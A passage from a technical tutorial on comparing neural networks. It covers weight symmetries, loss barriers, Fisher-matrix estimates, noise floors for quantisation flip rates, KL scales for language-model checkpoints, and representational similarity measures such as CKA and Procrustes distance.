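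### A network with four weights

Take a network with one input, two ReLU units and one output. The input weights are 3 and −1, the output weights are 1 and 2, and there are no biases:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The first unit is active for positive inputs and the second for negative ones. The graph is a V with a slope of 3 on the right and −2 on the left. The weights are (3, −1, 1, 2), and their norm is 3.87.

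| Change | New weights | Weight distance | Relative distance | Effect on the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two units | (−1, 3, 2, 1) | 5.83 | 1.51 | None |
| Multiply the first unit's input weight by 10 and divide its output weight by 10 | (30, −1, 0.1, 2) | 27.01 | 6.98 | None |
| Change the second unit's output weight from 2 to −2 | (3, −1, 1, −2) | 4.00 | 1.03 | Reverses the sign of the output for negative inputs |

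The only change that affects the function has the smallest distance. Measuring each layer separately doesn't help much. The sign change has a relative distance of 1.79 in the output layer and 0 in the input layer, while the harmless swap has 1.79 in the input layer and 0.63 in the output layer.

Two copies of the same function can be arbitrarily far apart. For example, a factor of 1,000 in the second row would give a distance of 2,997. Rescaling can also make a harmful change look small. In the original network, reversing the output for positive inputs means changing the first output weight from 1 to −1, a distance of 2. In the rescaled network, it means changing that weight from 0.1 to −0.1, a distance of 0.2.

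### Permutation and rescaling symmetries

These harmless changes are examples of symmetries, changes to the weights that leave the function the same for every input. Erdogan (2025), in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, writes the swap as follows for a network with one hidden layer and activation function $\sigma$:

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)=W_2P^\top\sigma(PW_1x)$$

The permutation matrix $P$ reorders the hidden units and $P^\top$ restores the original order. Because $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, reordering the units before or after applying $\sigma$ gives the same result. A hidden layer with 512 units has 512! orderings, a number with 1,167 digits.

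Rescaling works because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda z)=\lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $\lambda$. For deep networks, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, give each hidden unit $v$ its own positive factor $\lambda_v$ and fix the factor at 1 for inputs and outputs. The function stays the same if the weight from $u$ to $v$ and the bias of $v$ change by

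$$w_{u\to v}\mapsto\frac{\lambda_v}{\lambda_u}\,w_{u\to v},\qquad b_v\mapsto\lambda_v b_v$$

A ReLU network's weights can drift a long way without changing its function, because the rescalings that preserve the function form a continuous surface in weight space, unlike reorderings of the hidden units, which are separate points.

Symmetries also matter when merging networks by averaging their weights. The midpoint between the original four-weight network and its swapped copy is (1, 1, 1.5, 1.5). Both units are now active only for positive inputs, so the merged network returns zero for every negative input, even though the original and its copy compute the same function.

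The usual measure of this problem is the loss barrier, the largest rise in error along the straight line between two sets of weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, define it for a training loss $\ell$ as

$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\;\ell\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')$$

As the midpoint example shows, a barrier describes the networks between the two endpoints. It doesn't measure how far the endpoints themselves disagree.

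In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) from different random seeds. Each had about 500,000 weights and learned to sort elliptic curves into two classes (rank 0 and rank 1) using 128 numbers computed from each curve. Pairs of models agreed on 99.2% of test curves on average, and no pair agreed on less than 98.8%.

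Konda measured the barrier between two models as 1 minus the lowest accuracy of any model on the line between their weights. The barriers ranged from 0.18 to 0.89 over the 1,225 pairs, with a mean of 0.556. On average, the worst mixture of two nearly perfect classifiers was right only 44% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Konda did not align the units first, so differences in their order alone could account for much of the drop in accuracy.

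Most of the models' agreement on the test curves follows from their accuracy. They were right on about 99.1% of the curves, and two models that accurate must agree on at least 98.2%. They agreed on 99.2%, which, with only two classes, means they share a little over half of their errors. That supports Konda's view that the models learned much the same function.

### Aligning the units before measuring

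One remedy is to remove the symmetries before measuring the distance. Erdogan handles rescaling by dividing each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by the norm of its incoming weights, then multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. The four-weight network and its rescaled copy both become (1, −1, 3, 2), so the distance between them is zero, while the copy with the reversed sign is still 4 away.

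Reordering is harder. One method runs both networks on the same inputs, records the activations $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ of a layer, and looks for the permutation that brings them closest together:

$$P^*=\arg\min_P\lVert Z_A-PZ_B\rVert^2$$

For a single layer, finding the best reordering of neurons is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and fast exact algorithms exist. Another method matches the weights directly and needs no data, but Erdogan notes that ignoring the data reduces accuracy. In a deep network, reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, so the layers can't all be solved separately, and in practice the methods return approximate answers.

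A third method replaces the permutation with a matrix of continuous values, which gradient descent can adjust to lower the loss at the midpoint between the networks. Erdogan reports that using the loss in this way finds more effective permutations. The method is well suited to merging networks, but it no longer minimizes the distance between their weights.

Most of the distance may remain even after a good matching. Kwok and colleagues left distances measured after alignment out of their results because weight matching generally reduces the distance only a little. The two networks may have no unit-for-unit correspondence, or their weights may differ mainly in ways that don't affect what the networks compute on the data.

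*Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) illustrates the second possibility with two 3 × 3 weight matrices at a distance of 1.236, about three quarters of the norm of the first. For the input (0.974, −0.077, 0.213), both matrices give outputs of about (−0.34, 1.12, 0.60), but for some inputs at right angles to it, their outputs are very different. If nearly all the data lie along the direction of the first input, the two layers are interchangeable in practice, and no reordering would reveal this.

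The alternative is to compare outputs, which requires no alignment. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) discusses this approach for networks trained to predict the properties of other networks. Instead of reading a network's weights, the predictor can read that network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, called probes. These outputs are the same for all symmetric copies of the network.

### How much can a weight change affect the output?

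Without running the model, we can at least bound the effect of a weight change. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, start with the function $f(x)=abx$. If $a$ and $b$ each change by 10%, the output can change by up to 21%, because the changes multiply. For a network with $L$ layers, they prove that

$$\text{relative change in output}\;\le\; C^L\,\big[(1+D_1)(1+D_2)\cdots(1+D_L)-1\big],\qquad C=\kappa^2\,\frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

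Here $D_1,\dots,D_L$ are the layer-by-layer relative distances defined above, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the least and most that the activation function can stretch its input, and $\kappa$ is an upper limit on how unevenly any weight matrix stretches different directions. If every layer changes by 10%, the term in square brackets is 0.21 for two layers and 3.59 for sixteen.

The factor in front makes the bound too loose to use as an estimate. With $\alpha=\beta$ and a modest $\kappa$ of 10, the factor is $10^{32}$ for sixteen layers. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero. Bernstein and colleagues therefore drop the factor and treat the product as a model of how sensitive a network is to relative changes in its layers.

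They tested the idea on networks that classify handwritten digits, changing every layer by the same fraction of its norm along the loss gradient. With sixteen layers, the loss grew roughly exponentially with the size of the change, but with two layers it grew much more slowly. The same relative distance can therefore correspond to very different changes in loss in a shallow network and a deep one.

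### The Fisher matrix

For small changes, there is a more precise conversion from weights to outputs. As the previous section showed, a small shift in the logits produces a KL divergence of about half the variance of the shift. A small change $\delta$ in the weights shifts the logits in proportion to their gradients, and averaging over inputs gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta,\qquad F=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p(y|x)}\!\left[\nabla_\theta\log p(y|x)\;\nabla_\theta\log p(y|x)^\top\right]$$

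$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every weight. The inputs $x$ come from the data and the outputs $y$ from the model's own predictions. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* that many implementations instead use the gradients from ordinary training, which is less well justified and can behave differently.

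To try the formula on the four-weight network, let $f(x)$ be the logit for "yes" and fix the logit for "no" at zero. At $x=1$, the logit is 3 and the probability of "yes" is 0.953. The gradient of the logit with respect to the four weights is (1, 0, 3, 0), so on this one input

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\times0.045\times(\delta_1+3\delta_3)^2$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_3$ are the changes in the first unit's input and output weights.

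| Change to the first unit | Weight distance | Fisher estimate (nats) | Exact KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight from 1 to 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |
| Input weight × 1.01, output weight ÷ 1.01 | 0.03 | 0.0000 | 0 |
| Output weight from 1 to −1 | 2.00 | 0.81 | 2.72 |
| Input weight × 10, output weight ÷ 10 | 27.01 | 13.3 | 0 |

The formula works well for the small changes. It gives almost zero for the slight rescaling because the effects of the two weight changes cancel. For large changes, it can be too low or too high. It fails for the large rescaling because it assumes that sensitivity stays constant along a straight line, but the networks with the same function lie on the curve where the product of the two weights is 3.

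The estimate also depends on the inputs. At $x=1$ the second unit is inactive, so the Fisher estimate for changing its output weight from 2 to −2 is zero. The exact KL at that input is also zero, but the change makes the network behave very differently at $x=-1$.

### Cheaper estimates

For a model with 7 billion weights, the full Fisher matrix would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. The simplest way to shrink it is to keep only the diagonal, which has one number per weight. Elastic weight consolidation, a method for training a network on new tasks without losing old ones, uses this version to penalise changes to important weights. But the diagonal can't represent how changes to different weights cancel each other's effects. For the slight rescaling, it estimates 0.00004 nats instead of practically zero, and similar errors can add up over many units.

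Kronecker factorisation keeps more of the structure. It describes each layer with two smaller matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes 34 million numbers instead of 281 trillion.

Dhawan and colleagues argue that the larger problem is the quadratic formula itself. They found cases where even the exact version did poorly at preventing a network from forgetting earlier tasks. Their method multiplies the changed weights through the layers in full and approximates only the activation functions. For ReLU networks, it assumes each unit stays on or off as it was in the reference model. Instead of the data, it stores how often each unit is on and the mean and covariance of the inputs.

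On the four-weight network at $x=1$, this assumption correctly gives no change in the logit for the large rescaling. For the swap, it gives a logit of −2 instead of the correct 3, because the swap changes which unit is on. In tests on sequences of image tasks, the method did better than other compact approximations and was competitive with methods that store training examples.

When both models and some data are available, it is simpler to run the models and compare their outputs. In *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) measured function distance as the square root of the average squared difference in outputs. They generally needed only a few hundred inputs to estimate it to within a few percent.

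### Drift during training

Benjamin and colleagues were also among the first to test how closely weight distance tracks function distance during training. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and saved it after every epoch (one pass through the training data). Early in training, a given weight distance corresponded to a large change in function. The ratio of function distance to weight distance then fell, and it levelled off at about the time the test error stopped improving, although both the weights and the function kept changing.

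Over most of training, the function tended to change less in epochs when the weights moved more. Measured from the starting point, function distance rose with weight distance throughout training, but at a changing rate. The exact trends depended on training settings such as weight decay, so these results don't provide a factor for converting weight distance to function distance in other networks.

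A second experiment used three networks trained from different random starting weights. Their weights started far apart and moved further apart, but the functions they computed started close together, followed nearly the same path at first and separated only later. Measuring only the distance between weights would have made the three runs look unrelated from the first step.

Kishino and colleagues found a similar gap in language models. They used Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, and measured how far each model moved between training steps 120,000 and 130,000. If $t_0$ is the first of these steps, both squared distances followed power laws:

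$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{t_0}\rVert^2\propto|t-t_0|^{c_w},\qquad \lVert q_t-q_{t_0}\rVert^2\propto|t-t_0|^{c_q}$$

The vector $q$ is the centred log-likelihood vector from the previous section, so the second squared distance is proportional to the estimated KL divergence. The last two columns of the table convert the exponents into growth factors.

| Model size (weights) | Weight exponent $c_w$ | Output exponent $c_q$ | Growth in squared weight distance, 1,000 to 10,000 steps | Growth in KL, 1,000 to 10,000 steps |
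|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.1 | 0.15 | 12.6× | 1.4× |
| 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.20 | 6.8× | 1.6× |
| 1.4 billion | 0.91 | 0.21 | 8.1× | 1.6× |
| 2.8 billion | 0.90 | 0.26 | 7.9× | 1.8× |
| 6.9 billion | 0.92 | 0.33 | 8.3× | 2.1× |

A random walk would give an exponent of 1. The weights therefore moved almost like a random walk, while the predictions stayed in a much smaller region. Someone who saw only the weights would conclude that the models were still changing steadily.

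Kishino and colleagues suggest that many different weights produce the same predictions because of permutation symmetry and directions in which the Fisher matrix is flat, though they describe this explanation as preliminary. Flat directions seem the more direct explanation, since a gradual drift doesn't swap units. The evidence covers only one model family and checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. The output exponent rises with model size, so the gap may be narrower in larger models.

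### Copies that share a starting point

Weight distance is most defensible when both models descend from the same weights, which usually makes alignment unnecessary. Even then, a larger distance doesn't necessarily mean a larger change in behaviour.

Kwok and colleagues tested this by making two copies of a network, perturbing one, and then training both on the same data in the same order. With a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a loss barrier between the trained copies. The same perturbation had much less effect when made even 0.5% of the way through training. Weight matching didn't lower the barriers at all, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions and not just different orderings of their units, though a better matching method might have found a reordering that this one missed.

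Larger weight distances went with higher barriers in these image classifiers, but the two had little or no correlation in fine-tuned language models. This is a serious limitation because people most often compare the weights of fine-tuned models, although a barrier is only indirect evidence of a difference in outputs.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how well weight distance predicts the loss of old abilities, which users care about. They trained a small network to classify clothing images and to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone, using several training methods, and measured how much its accuracy on clothing fell. To compare weight distance with other predictors of this drop, they fitted a quadratic curve to each and reported its $R^2$.

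KL divergence from the original model, measured only on digits, had an $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with 0.80 for total variation and 0.34 for the sum of absolute weight changes. Weighting squared weight changes by the Fisher matrix gave 0.58, even though the matrix was computed on the old task's inputs, which should have been an advantage.

The advantage of KL may be smaller in large models. In one set of experiments with language models, the $R^2$ for KL was 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and the loss of other abilities across its models, methods and datasets, and notes that a larger KL doesn't always mean more forgetting.

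The layer-by-layer distance has a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues compared six base language models of 3 to 14 billion weights with their instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained versions. How much a layer's activations had changed, relative to those of other layers, was essentially uncorrelated with how much its weights had changed (median rank correlation −0.014).

They then copied a block of neighbouring layers from each reasoning-trained model into its instruction-tuned counterpart. In all 18 combinations of model and test, blocks chosen by the change in activations gave higher average accuracy on maths problems than blocks with the same number of layers chosen because their weights had moved most.

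Weight distance still has good uses. If two models otherwise run identically, a distance of exactly zero proves that they are the same, without any test data. Measuring the distance layer by layer shows whether fine-tuning changed layers that were supposed to stay frozen. Weight distance is also a reasonable way to set the size of small perturbations of a single kind in a single model, where KL grows roughly with the square of the distance. It is not reliable for comparing noise with pruning, or one model with another, because changes of the same size then lie in directions that affect the output differently.

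Even a count of changed weights can be misleading, because it can depend on the number format used in training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed only a small share of a model's weights, as other researchers had reported, but they traced this in their own runs to bfloat16, a 16-bit format too coarse to record very small updates. When they repeated the training in 32-bit format, performance was the same, but the updates were no longer sparse.

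## How large must a difference be to count as large?

To judge whether a flip rate is large, we need to compare it with the flip rates from other changes, such as restarting or retraining the model. Suppose a compressed copy of a model has a flip rate of 0.9%. If restarting the original model also flips 0.9% of its answers, the compression may have had no effect of its own. If restarts never flip an answer and retraining flips 5%, the effect of the compression is real but small.

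Running the same model twice gives the noise floor, the difference that appears when nothing has changed. Retraining with another random seed shows how much models from the same training recipe differ by chance. A random perturbation of the same size as the actual change shows whether that change had more effect than a random one would. Comparison with an unrelated model gives the upper end of the scale.

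### The same model run twice

The same weights can give different outputs for the same input. Computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, the next number that can be represented after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still leaves 256. Adding the two 1s first, then adding 256, gives 258. A graphics processor adds up thousands of numbers for each output, and the order can depend on how many requests it handles at once (the batch size) and on which of several equivalent low-level programs, or kernels, the software picks.

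Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured the effect on two decision models, which choose one option from a fixed list. They asked each model the same 2,400 questions and counted the answers that changed. vLLM and llama.cpp are programs for running language models.

| What changed | Flips, 9-billion-weight model | Flips, 27-billion-weight model |
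|---|---|---|
| Restart, 16-bit model in llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, 16-bit model in vLLM | 0 | 4 (0.17%) |
| Restart, 8-bit model in vLLM | 5 (0.21%) | 0 |
| Restart, 4-bit model in vLLM | 20 (0.83%) | 22 (0.92%) |
| Different program, 16-bit model | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size 8 instead of 1 | 8 (0.33%) | 15 (0.62%) |
| Different kernel for some layers | 10 (0.42%) | 14 (0.58%) |
| 8-bit quantisation (two formats) | 21 and 51 | 25 and 39 |
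| 4-bit quantisation (two formats) | 139 and 139 | 84 and 136 |

The effects of 4-bit quantisation are clearly larger than any of the noise, while the 8-bit effects are closer to it. The gentler 8-bit format flipped 21 of the smaller model's answers, about as many as restarting the 4-bit model did. But that 8-bit copy ran in llama.cpp, where restarting the 16-bit model flipped no answers, so quantisation probably still caused the 21 flips. The noise floor should come from the same software and, if possible, the same number format as the comparison.

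A single restart is not enough to estimate the floor. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the larger 4-bit model a third time, the number of flipped answers ranged from 4 to 22, depending on which two runs they compared. The floor also depends on the measure. Restarting the larger 16-bit model in vLLM changed the exact output numbers on 93% of the questions but flipped only four answers.

Higher precision can reduce the noise floor to zero. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Khan and Tiwari reran a decision model with 421 million weights in 32-bit arithmetic, with different batch sizes and question order, and none of its 2,294 answers flipped. They used the same machine and software throughout, so changing either could still add some noise.

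*How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (Lu and Ni, 2026) reports a noise floor of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per 768-token sequence for the language model Qwen3-8B when the order of additions changes. That is at most 0.0003 nats per token. Lu and Ni's 4-bit copy of the same model differed from the original by 29.7 nats per 256 tokens, or 0.116 per token, about 400 times the floor. For plain 8-bit rounding, Felicio found a median KL of 0.0009 nats per token, only three or four times the floor. Fixing the order of additions in software can remove the noise, but in Lu and Ni's test it cut the speed to 55% of normal.

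Computing KL can add errors of its own. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that converting logits from one 16-bit format (FP16) to another (bfloat16) before computing KL changed the results for 8-bit copies by 31 to 124%. In a layer-by-layer test at 8 bits, a standard PyTorch function running in FP16 returned negative averages for 24 layers, although true KL is never negative. At 4 bits, the same function was off by at most 3.5%.

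### The same recipe trained again

Churn is the disagreement that retraining alone causes. Milani Fard and colleagues studied how to reduce it in *Launch and Iterate* (2016). Khan and Tiwari note that later researchers treated churn as a problem in itself, because people and programs that rely on a model have to cope when its answers change.

No two of Konda's 50 small transformers, which differed only in their random seeds, disagreed on more than 1.2% of test curves. If someone retrained one of these models with extra data and 1% of its answers changed, the change could be entirely churn (random variation between training runs), but a 5% change would be well outside that range.

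Retraining several times is safer, because one run can be unusual. Nine retrained copies of the language model Pythia-410M are public, and two of them had sudden jumps in error during training. Kishino and colleagues found that these two were much further from the other copies, and left them out of their baseline. Someone who retrained only once and got such a run would set the baseline far too high.

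### A random change of the same size

We can test whether a method does unusual damage by comparing it with random noise of the same size. Matching the weight distance shows whether the method moved the weights in an especially harmful direction, while matching the KL shows whether it flips more answers than its KL would suggest. Felicio made the second comparison by calculating the effect of random noise on the logits. At the same KL, the noise produced a median of 14% more flips than real compression methods did, so by this measure ordinary compression does slightly less damage than noise.

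Lu and Ni found an exception in Qwen3-32B. Its 4-bit copy had a KL of 193 nats per sequence, compared with 29.7 for the 8-billion-weight model. Almost all of that divergence came from one of the 448 weight matrices. Quantising only that matrix gave 196 nats, while quantising all the others gave 27.

The cause was the direction of the rounding errors rather than their size. Lu and Ni compared the KL with a prediction that accounts for the size of the errors but assumes that their signs are unrelated to the model's sensitivities. When they rounded each weight in the matrix to the nearest allowed value and scaled the errors down to a quarter, the KL was 33 times the prediction. When they rounded up or down at random instead, the KL was about 0.9 times the prediction.

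### A scale for language models

Kishino and colleagues used log-likelihood vectors to measure many kinds of change on one scale, in bits per byte of text. The last column converts their medians to nats per token by multiplying by 4 × 0.693, assuming four bytes per token, which is typical for English.

| Models compared | Median (bits per byte) | Mean (bits per byte) | Median (nats per token, approximate) |
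|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.03 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training | 0.067 | 0.078 | 0.19 |
| Different seeds (Pythia-410M) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantisation | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.3 |
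| Two models from the same family | 0.95 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Any two models | 2.2 | 5.3 | 6.1 |

A difference of 0.1 bits per byte would be large between late checkpoints, which typically differ by 0.01 to 0.05, but small between unrelated models. For comparison, the best model in the study needed about 0.71 bits per byte to encode the texts. In several rows the mean is far above the median because a few pairs of models are very far apart.

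### The quantisation values don't fit

On this scale, rounding a model to 8 bits changes it nearly four times as much as retraining Pythia-410M from another seed, which is hard to believe. The 8-bit value of 0.44 bits per byte is about 1.2 nats per token, roughly 1,400 times Felicio's median for 8-bit rounding. The 4-bit value is about 13 times Felicio's 4-bit median of 0.108. Taken literally, a KL of 1.2 nats per token would mean that the 8-bit copy has 3.4 times the original's perplexity on text the original wrote. Yet Dutta and colleagues found an 8-bit scheme that left a model's answers nearly unchanged.

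The method of estimation could explain some of the gap. Kishino and colleagues add up the differences in log-probability over a whole text and then square the total. Let $d_t$ be the difference at token $t$, after centring, in a text of $T$ tokens. Then

$$\tfrac12\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t\Big)^2\;\le\;T\cdot\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t^2$$

The sum on the right, without the factor $T$, is roughly the total KL measured token by token. The whole-text figure is about the same on average if the differences are positive and negative at random, but $T$ times as large if they all have the same sign and size. The texts average 972 bytes, or about 243 tokens, so this effect could account for the 13-fold gap at 4 bits, but not the 1,400-fold gap at 8 bits.

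The paper's appendices don't resolve the problem. The one on estimation derives standard errors, and the one on quantisation only names the 50 models and the software library, bitsandbytes. Felicio's figures come mainly from simulated rounding on other models and texts, which would explain some difference, but hardly a factor of 1,400.

Two details suggest that something other than rounding moved the quantised models. The 8-bit and 4-bit values are nearly equal, although Felicio's medians differ by a factor of 120. Quantising to 8 bits also shifted different models in nearly the same direction. The cosine between their shifts averaged 0.91 to 0.98 within three model families, and 0.67 even for models picked at random.

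Kishino and colleagues conclude that quantisation has a structured effect. But the same pattern could appear if the software computed the two sets of log-likelihoods differently, for example because a setting had changed. Rerunning the unquantised models with the setup used for the quantised ones would test this. Until someone does that, the gap remains unexplained, and 0.44 and 0.49 are poor guides to the usual effect of quantisation.

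### Every divergence depends on the inputs

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, make the choice of inputs part of the definition of distance. In simplified form, the distance between models $f$ and $g$ is

$$D_\mu(f,g)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\big[d(f(x),g(x))\big]$$

where $d$ compares the two outputs for one input and $\mu$ is the distribution that the inputs come from. A different $\mu$ can give a different distance, even though neither model has changed.

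An average over $\mu$ can also hide a large change on rare inputs. Suppose copy A of a model gives completely different answers on 1% of inputs and matches the original exactly on the other 99%. Copy B differs very slightly on every input.

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation on the rare 1% of inputs | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total variation on the other 99% | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
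| Average if the rare inputs become half of all inputs | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The average doesn't distinguish the two copies until the mix of inputs changes. KL has the same problem: if copy A diverged by 10 nats per token on the rare inputs, its average would be 0.1, about the same as that of an ordinary 4-bit copy. Reporting the highest percentiles, or a separate average for each kind of input, would reveal the difference if the test set contains some of the rare inputs. A random sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none.

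Wu and colleagues give a formula for how far an average over $t$ random inputs can be from the true value. If $d$ is the squared distance between two outputs and never exceeds $C$, then

$$P\big(|\hat D-D_\mu|\ge\epsilon\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2t\epsilon^2}{C^2}\right)$$

With the 600 prompts used, the formula guarantees an error below 0.055$C$ with 95% confidence. But a complete change on 1% of inputs would add only 0.01$C$ to the average, and guaranteeing an error below that would take more than 18,000 prompts. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual error would usually be much smaller.

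Khan and Tiwari's experiments show how much the inputs matter. They tested compressed copies of their decision model on 1,221 questions like those in its training data and on 800 public benchmark questions unlike anything it had trained on.

| Change to the model | Flips on familiar questions | Flips on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (bfloat16) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 6-bit rounding | 1.3% | 5.9% |
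| 4-bit rounding | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Removing the top 6 layers | 0.9% | 9.1% |

The original model was much less confident on the unfamiliar questions. Its top two options were within one nat of each other on 59% of them, compared with 4% of the familiar ones, so small changes could easily reverse their order. The flip rate for 4-bit rounding therefore depends on the mix of questions. It would be 4.3% if all were familiar, 6.0% if one in ten were unfamiliar, and 21.4% if all were unfamiliar.

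Weighting the questions differently changes the measured difference, even when the questions stay the same. Blagojevich and Sunderland used 12 tasks of different sizes, and giving each task equal weight raised the flip rates of their quantised models by 26 to 36%.

A few odd texts can have a similar effect on an average divergence. When Kishino and colleagues compared successive Pythia checkpoints, they removed the 300 of their 10,000 texts with the most erratic log-likelihoods. The most extreme was a repeating string of digits and letters. When they drew a fresh sample from the same corpus for one Pythia model, the new distances correlated at 0.99 with the old ones, so 10,000 texts were enough to represent that corpus. They did not test how the distances change on other kinds of text.

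A test that finds no flips also limits the flip rate only for questions from the same source. Khan and Tiwari point out that if 300 new questions produce no flips, the flip rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence, since a 1% rate would produce no flips only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Their bfloat16 copy changed 3 of 1,221 answers to familiar questions, so it would have about an even chance of showing no flips on 300 of them. It changed 18 of 800 answers to unfamiliar questions, where its chance would be about one in a thousand.

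## When do hidden activations need comparing too?

Two models can give the same outputs on every input and still need different explanations. Suppose a copy of the two-pixel classifier has an extra step before its last layer that replaces the hidden activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their sum, $h_1 + h_2$, and their difference, $h_1 - h_2$. The copy's last layer adds these two numbers to get the "left" logit and subtracts the second from the first to get the "right" logit. The logits are then $2h_1$ and $2h_2$, the same as in the original classifier.

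The original's first hidden unit is active only when the left pixel is brighter, but the copy's first hidden activation is the contrast between the pixels, $|x_1-x_2|$, whichever is brighter. A probe (a small classifier trained on hidden activations) or a sparse autoencoder fitted to the original would give wrong results on the copy. So to test explanations of internal layers, we need to compare activations as well as outputs.

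Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the general recipe for such copies. If $X$ holds a layer's activations and $W$ the next layer's weights, then for any invertible matrix $A$

$$(XA)(A^{-1}W)=XW$$

so the activations change but nothing after them does.

If two networks give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But a similarity score can miss a difference in activations. If we swap the classifier's hidden activations and leave its last layer alone, its "left" and "right" outputs are swapped, yet any measure that ignores the order of units still gives a perfect similarity score. Klabunde and colleagues conclude in their survey that we can't generally expect representational and functional measures to correlate.

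### Which differences should not count?

To compare two layers, we run both models on the same $n$ inputs, record the representations as matrices $X$ and $Y$, and usually subtract each unit's mean activation. Every measure ignores certain transformations, and each choice of which to ignore has a drawback.

| Transformation ignored | Formula | What the measure can no longer detect |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | $XP$, $P$ a permutation | Which unit does which job |
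| Rotation or reflection | $XQ$, with $Q^\top Q=I$ | How information is divided among units |
| Uniform scaling | $aX$, with $a>0$ | The overall size of the activations |
| Any invertible linear map | $XA$ | Which directions vary a lot and which vary little |

Kornblith and colleagues recommend ignoring only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling when comparing activations (reordering units is a special case of these). Ignoring every invertible linear map seems natural, since the next layer can undo any of them. But they point out that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, an invertible map can turn any full-rank matrix of activations into any other, so a measure that ignored all such maps would give every full-rank representation the same score. They add that these maps affect training, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions with the most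 variance.

That advice suits comparisons of whole layers, but not explanations of single units. The sum-and-difference copy is a reflection of the original, enlarged by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so a measure that follows the advice scores the two as identical. To check a claim about one unit, we need a measure that ignores the order of the units but is sensitive to rotation, such as the average correlation between matched units.

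### CKA and Procrustes distance

The most popular measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

It is equivalent to making a table, for each model, of the dot products between its activations on every pair of inputs, and then taking the cosine between the two tables. It ranges from 0 to 1, and 1 means the tables are proportional.

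Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one matrix to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}$$

The last term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality, but CKA does not. Many researchers first divide each matrix by its norm, so that uniform scaling doesn't affect the distance.

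For a small example, take four inputs and two units:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-2&0\\0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=XQ=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&1.6\\-1.2&-1.6\\-0.8&0.6\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

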